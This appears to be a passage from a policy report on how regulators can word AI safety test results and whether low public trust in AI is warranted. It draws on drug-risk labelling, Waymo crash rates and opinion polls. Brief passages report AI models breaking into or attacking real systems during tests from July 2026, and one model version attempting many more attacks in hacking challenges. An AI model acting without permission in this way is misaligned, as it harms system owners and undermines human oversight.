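The research on drugs also offers some guidance on wording. Here are four things a message can include and the mistakes they could prevent:

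| Element | Mistake it could prevent |
|---|---|
| Scope: which version, task and users | Assuming that one test covers everything |
| Failure rate, with the number of cases | Hearing "tested" as "never fails" |
| What nobody tested | Assuming that silence means safety |
| Expiry date | Relying on a result after the system has changed |

Giving people numbers is the approach with the best evidence. Schwartz and Woloshin designed a one-page "Drug Facts Box" that shows how often good and bad outcomes happen with and without a drug. In one study, 97 per cent of people read the percentages correctly. In a randomised trial with 231 people, 68 per cent of those who saw drug adverts with a box chose the better of two heartburn drugs, compared with 31 per cent of those who saw ordinary adverts. Schwartz and Woloshin own shares in a company they founded to produce the boxes, so independent trials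 would be welcome.

Safety messages also need to give absolute risks, because a relative change doesn't show how large the risk is. One advert claimed that the drug Lipitor cut the risk of stroke "by nearly half", but the absolute fall was 1.3 percentage points over four years. A government could likewise announce that a new chatbot makes half as many dangerous mistakes as the old one. That might mean a fall from 10 per cent to 5 per cent or from 0.002 per cent to 0.001 per cent, which warrant different reactions.

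A safety message that states what nobody tested resembles the sentence in Schwartz and Woloshin's trial about new drugs needing time to prove their safety. There is less direct evidence for giving the message an expiry date, but AI systems change much faster than medicines. In AISI's simulated hacking challenges, Mythos 5 attempted attacks about 200 times as often as Mythos 5.1. Applying one version's result to the other would have been badly wrong, and an update can make a model worse as easily as better.

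In December 2026, the White House repeated its assessment that AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The sentence allows for a threat that is immediate but limited, or widespread but some years away, but a hurried reader may remember only that there is no threat. Officials may have had good reason not to describe the weaknesses, since details could help attackers, but they could still have given a date for their next assessment.

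Suppose a health regulator has tested the insurer's chatbot and wants to tell patients. A typical message might be:

> Our experts have tested this chatbot and found it safe for patients.

Here is a version that includes all four elements, with invented figures:

> In November 2026 we gave version 3 of this chatbot 1,000 English descriptions of medical emergencies in adults. It failed to recommend urgent care for 100 of them. We did not test its advice about medicines or children, and we do not know how patients act on its answers. This result expires on 31 May 2027, or sooner if the company changes the model. If you think you may be having an emergency, call an ambulance first.

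Daniel, who has a tight chest, would learn from this not to start with the chatbot. Ruth would learn that the regulator had not checked the chatbot's advice on blood thinners. The chatbot is at its best on that subject, so even an accurate message could leave her trusting it too little. The regulator could fix this by testing the chatbot on drug interactions and publishing that result separately.

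The new version is about six times as long, and the insurer might put only "Tested by the regulator" on its home page. The regulator could let the insurer mention the test only if it gives the failure rate and expiry date alongside. Before publishing, the regulator should show one version to a random half of a few hundred patients and the other version to the rest, then ask them all what was tested, how often the chatbot failed and what they would do if their chest felt tight. If patients who read the longer version still thought the test covered medicines, the regulator would need to rewrite it.

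## Whether low public trust is an error to correct

Governments that want people to use AI have reason to worry about low public trust. The British government called trust a critical driver of adoption in its 2023 white paper on regulating AI, and the European Commission treated trustworthiness as a condition of uptake in its 2020 white paper. Milmo (2025), in *Many Britons view AI as risk to economy, says Tony Blair thinktank*, reports that the Tony Blair Institute found lack of trust to be the biggest barrier to adoption and urged the government to convince the public of AI's benefits. Companies make similar appeals, as Mark Zuckerberg did when he signed the White House accord.

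The argument for raising trust has four premises:

1. People get the benefits of AI only if they use it.
2. They will use it only if they trust it.
3. They trust it less than the evidence of its safety warrants.
4. Governments and companies can raise trust where it is too low without raising it where it is already high enough.

Advocates rarely state the last two, but the argument fails without them. If people's distrust matches the evidence, persuading them to trust AI more means misleading them.

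### Benefits, use and trust

People can benefit from AI they don't use. A patient gains if her hospital's software spots a tumour, and a pedestrian gains if the driverless car approaching a crossing is safer than one with a human driver. Using AI doesn't guarantee a benefit either. A robotaxi ride may make travel safer if it replaces a car journey, but probably not if it replaces a train journey.

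Many Americans use chatbots without much trust in AI, and Britons seem to do the same. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* reports that half of them use AI every week despite worries about privacy and trust.

Trust may still affect how much people use AI and what they use it for. King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) found that 42 per cent of British adults deliberately limit their use, largely because of concerns about privacy and security. A campaign about AI's benefits would not address those concerns, though better data protection might. The Tony Blair Institute's poll does not clearly support such a campaign either. It found that 38 per cent of Britons saw AI as a risk to the economy and 20 per cent as an opportunity, but someone can hold either view without thinking that AI is unsafe to use.

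Trust probably matters more for robotaxis than for chatbots, because passengers can't check the car's decisions before it acts on them and usually have another way to travel.

### Robotaxis, the best case of undertrust

In January 2025 AAA, a federation of American motoring clubs, surveyed about 1,000 drivers. F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025) reports that 61 per cent feared riding in a self-driving vehicle, down from 66 per cent a year earlier. Puma's *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* reports that 13 per cent would trust one, up from 9 per cent.

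*Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (Zhang, Steinbach and colleagues, 2026) found that drivers had become less comfortable with fully automated robotaxis but more comfortable with fully automated trains. More recently, *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* (Broderick, 2026) reported signs that Americans were becoming more open to robotaxis.

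Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver by March 2026. Waymo publishes these crash rates, which count every crash regardless of who was at fault:

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
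| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 | 82% | 77% to 86% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 0.01 | 0.23 | 94% | 83% to 99% |

The intervals were calculated for this report from the published figures and account only for chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes. The last interval is the widest because it is based on about three crashes, compared with the 50 expected at the human rate.

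The human rates come from police records of passenger-vehicle crashes on the same kinds of road in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 73 per cent instead of 82, so most of the reduction doesn't depend on the adjustment.

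Waymo's researchers have published their methods in peer-reviewed journals, but these papers cover fewer miles. A 2025 paper by Kusano and colleagues covers 56.7 million miles. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* reports that it found 85 per cent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries. At the human rate in the table, that means about two crashes instead of 13. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 44 to 98 per cent.

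AAA's respondents could not have seen these results in January 2025, but earlier ones pointed the same way. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a 2024 paper in which Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 80 per cent below the human rate over 7.1 million miles.

A careful driver may object that the average human driver is a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If she has half as many injury crashes per mile as the average driver, Waymo's rate would still be about 64 per cent lower than hers. To match it, she would need to have 82 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile than average.

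Newer cars don't explain the gap either. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall, and 90 per cent fewer than people driving the latest vehicles with modern driver assistance. The comparison is not fully independent, because Waymo worked on it with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

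Public opinion can be compared with safety evidence more directly in Los Angeles than in a national survey. MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that most of the county's residents doubted the safety of robotaxis in spring 2026, and only 5 per cent had recently used one. By then, Waymo's cars had driven 51.8 million miles in the area. They had 62 per cent fewer injury crashes than expected at the human rate, and no crashes with serious injuries, compared with about eight expected.

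So people in Los Angeles are probably wrong if they think a Waymo is more likely than an ordinary car to injure somebody on a city street. But people can fear self-driving cars without overestimating the risk. Some may dislike giving up control even to a car they believe is safer, and AAA did not ask drivers how often they thought self-driving cars crash.

### What the crash rates leave out

AAA asked about self-driving vehicles in general, but Waymo's record doesn't show how safe a competitor with worse software would be. Most Americans live outside the areas that Waymo's figures cover. The covered areas get no significant snow, so a driver in Minnesota has little evidence about how the cars would handle winter there.

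Deaths are too rare to compare separately. Americans suffer roughly 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles, so only two or three would be expected over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. The mileage figure also comes from Waymo. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids relying on it by comparing the types of crashes that automated and human-driven cars have. The results are consistent with Waymo's large reduction in intersection crashes, but this method cannot measure how often the cars crash.

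Crash rates also miss dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in which Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses in Austin, Texas. *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (Claims Journal, 2026) describes several later problems. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the November recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's whole fleet.

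| Date | Event | Reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Waymo recalls 3,067 vehicles over the school bus incidents | None given |
| January 2026 | A Waymo hits a child near a school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies investigate | Minor injuries |
| November 2026 | Federal regulators ask whether the school bus fix failed | None given |
| November 2026 | California bars Waymo from freeways after its cars enter construction zones | No collisions or injuries, according to Waymo |
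| November 2026 | Waymo recalls its fleet over closed freeway lanes and, separately, police directing traffic | One collision, involving police directions |

Most of the school bus violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed the fix. A parent in Austin could accept every figure in Waymo's crash table and still reasonably worry about its cars near school buses. The human crash rates also exclude freeways, so they are no reason to worry less about the closed lanes.

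The reduction in injuries already accounts for any injuries that these faults caused on city streets before April 2026, so the faults don't cancel it out. But they show that the reduction applies only to certain roads and a certain period. The Santa Monica crash may also have influenced the Los Angeles survey, which began a few weeks later in the same county.

### Did the 2026 incidents change opinion?

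People who think low trust is reasonable can point to the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed from July 2026 onwards, in which AI models broke into or attacked real systems during tests. If distrust follows evidence, concern should have risen after these disclosures.

Quinnipiac University asked Americans the same question before and after the first disclosures. In March, 55 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. In September, 53 per cent did, according to Quinnipiac's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share expecting more good than harm was 34 per cent both times. Sampling error could hide a small rise in pessimism, but probably not a large one.

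YouGov's results suggest a larger shift in opinion. In the US, *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing worry in September. In Britain, *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported the same after a week of public warnings about AI.

CBS News found in September that most Americans worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Its May survey found that a majority expected AI to take away jobs (CBS News, 2026). The results concern different fears, so the difference between them is not a trend.

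The findings from Quinnipiac and YouGov can both be right. If a model breaks into a company's systems during a hacking test, that shows it can act without permission, but not that it gives bad advice about recipes. Someone who followed the evidence closely might worry more about autonomous AI without expecting more harm in her daily life. Even in September, though, Quinnipiac found that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33 per cent were more concerned about AI agents acting autonomously.

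Many people were already worried before the July incidents. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27 per cent of American voters thought in early June that AI was likely to cause human extinction, although only 6 per cent ranked AI among their top two issues. By Jacovi and colleagues' test, that earlier distrust would be warranted only if other failings of AI had caused it.

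Fear of job losses is a rival explanation for rising concern about AI. TechSpot's *Pew survey* reports that in late June, 71 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 64 per cent two years earlier. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) links young people's growing concern to the same fear. In Britain, worry about employment rose by 13 percentage points in a year, according to the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising*.

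Politics may matter too, since the September polls came shortly before the US midterm elections. YouGov found that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. That gap alone doesn't show that the campaign changed anyone's mind. The two groups should have moved apart if party messages were driving the rise in concern, and both should have become more worried if the incidents were driving it, though people may also have heard different accounts of the incidents.

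News coverage is the hardest influence to separate from the incidents themselves, because most people learned of the incidents from the news. It could help to give a random half of a sample an accurate account of the incidents, then ask everyone in the sample how much they trust AI. Comparing the two halves would measure the effect of the facts, although people outside the experiment may have heard an exaggerated version or nothing at all.

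A survey that returns to the same people would also be better than most polls. Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) interviewed 1,320 American adults between 16 June and 19 July, 1,241 of whom had taken part in the previous round. The interviews ended two days before OpenAI's disclosure. Interviewing the same people again would show how many changed their minds, and whether those who had heard about the incidents changed more.

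It is also unclear whether trust fell for the companies involved or for the whole industry. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons had a negative view of the big AI companies, and Quinnipiac found that 74 per cent of Americans had little or no trust in those companies' leaders. Both results came after the first disclosures, and neither compares companies that had an incident with those that did not.

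A pollster making that comparison would need each company's net trust before and after July. If net trust fell by six points for OpenAI and by four for a company with no known incident, only two points of the drop would be specific to OpenAI. Even that difference could be misleading. Anthropic found its July incidents by searching its own records, so a company that never looked could have the same problem and keep its reputation.

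### What expert optimism shows

Experts are much more hopeful about AI than the public, which might suggest that the public is too worried. Stanford HAI reports a 2024 Pew survey of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, who were authors or presenters at AI-related conferences. These are the shares who expected AI to have a positive impact over the next 20 years:

| Area | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
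| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% |
| News | 18% | 10% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

The experts know more about what AI can do, so their optimism is some evidence that it will be useful, but only weak evidence that current systems are safe. Suppose a diagnostic system saves 100 patients a year and causes the deaths of 20 who would otherwise have lived. An expert could correctly call its impact positive, but a patient would still have good reason to insist on a second opinion.

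The experts differ from the public in more than knowledge. People who think AI will do great good are more likely to choose a career in it, and many experts' incomes depend on its success. Someone who builds language models may know little about how patients act on medical advice. But the experts were nearly as pessimistic as the public about AI's effect on elections, so they don't approve of AI in every area.

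Part of the disagreement is about how quickly AI will improve. In a separate set of forecasts that Stanford HAI describes, the public expected slower progress than experts in 71 per cent of the cases where the two groups disagreed. People who expect slower progress will expect fewer benefits, even if they agree with experts about AI's dangers.

The Pew survey also took place almost two years before the July 2026 disclosures. Researchers could better test whether the public is too fearful by asking both groups to guess a measured failure rate, such as a robotaxi's injury crashes per million miles.

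### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill, who gave the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures on trust, rejects the aim of increasing trust in general. She thinks people should trust those who are trustworthy and withhold trust from those who are not. The decision to trust someone depends on whether they are competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. In a 2013 talk, she gave the example of a teacher she would trust to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus.

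On this view, a poll showing low trust in AI can't establish that anything has gone wrong. People with chest pain are right not to rely on the insurer's chatbot, and a campaign that persuaded them to rely on it would make matters worse. O'Neill thinks institutions should give people evidence they can use to judge for themselves. She is sceptical of transparency that only releases more information, since people may not be able to understand or check it.

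Her position bears directly on whether anyone can raise trust only where it is too low. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles, one robotaxi company has one, and another has eight. A general campaign persuades people to switch 20 million miles of car journeys to each company:

| | Safer company | More dangerous company | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury crashes if people drive themselves | 80 | 80 | 160 |
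| Injury crashes after the campaign | 20 | 160 | 180 |

The campaign raises trust in both companies and causes 20 extra injury crashes. If the two crash rates had been published instead, and people had switched only to the safer company, there would have been 60 fewer injury crashes than before the campaign.

The experiment with longer chatbot explanations showed that trust is easy to raise indiscriminately. Raising it selectively is also possible when good evidence exists and people can understand it, as they did in Schwartz and Woloshin's drug trials.

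The best reply to O'Neill's position is that waiting for people to work out whom to trust can lead to deaths. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that this caused about 1,500 extra road deaths over the following year, though later researchers have questioned how much of the increase came from people avoiding planes. In a 2017 study for the research organisation RAND, Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled the introduction of self-driving cars. In most of their scenarios, allowing cars that were only slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting for nearly perfect ones.

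If fear keeps people from switching 100 million miles of ordinary driving to Waymo's cars, about 320 more crashes will injure someone, based on Waymo's figures and assuming the difference in crash rates holds. The number would be lower if some robotaxi trips replaced train journeys, or if the cars drove many extra miles between passengers. Some of the people hurt would be pedestrians and cyclists who had no say in the choice.

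This is a strong argument against treating distrust as automatically safe. But it depends on good evidence that the new system is safer than what people use now. That evidence exists for Waymo on city streets but not for most uses of chatbots. Where it exists, O'Neill could agree that people should trust the system more.

People still disagree about what to do when the public doesn't respond to good evidence. Few passengers have time to study crash statistics, and people who think fear leads to deaths may favour simpler, more persuasive messages. Such messages can work faster, but they also make it easier for people to trust things that nobody has shown to be safe. A regulator can avoid some of this problem by judging each use separately on the public's behalf. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways, where they had entered construction zones, but let them keep driving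 on the city streets where their safety record is strong.
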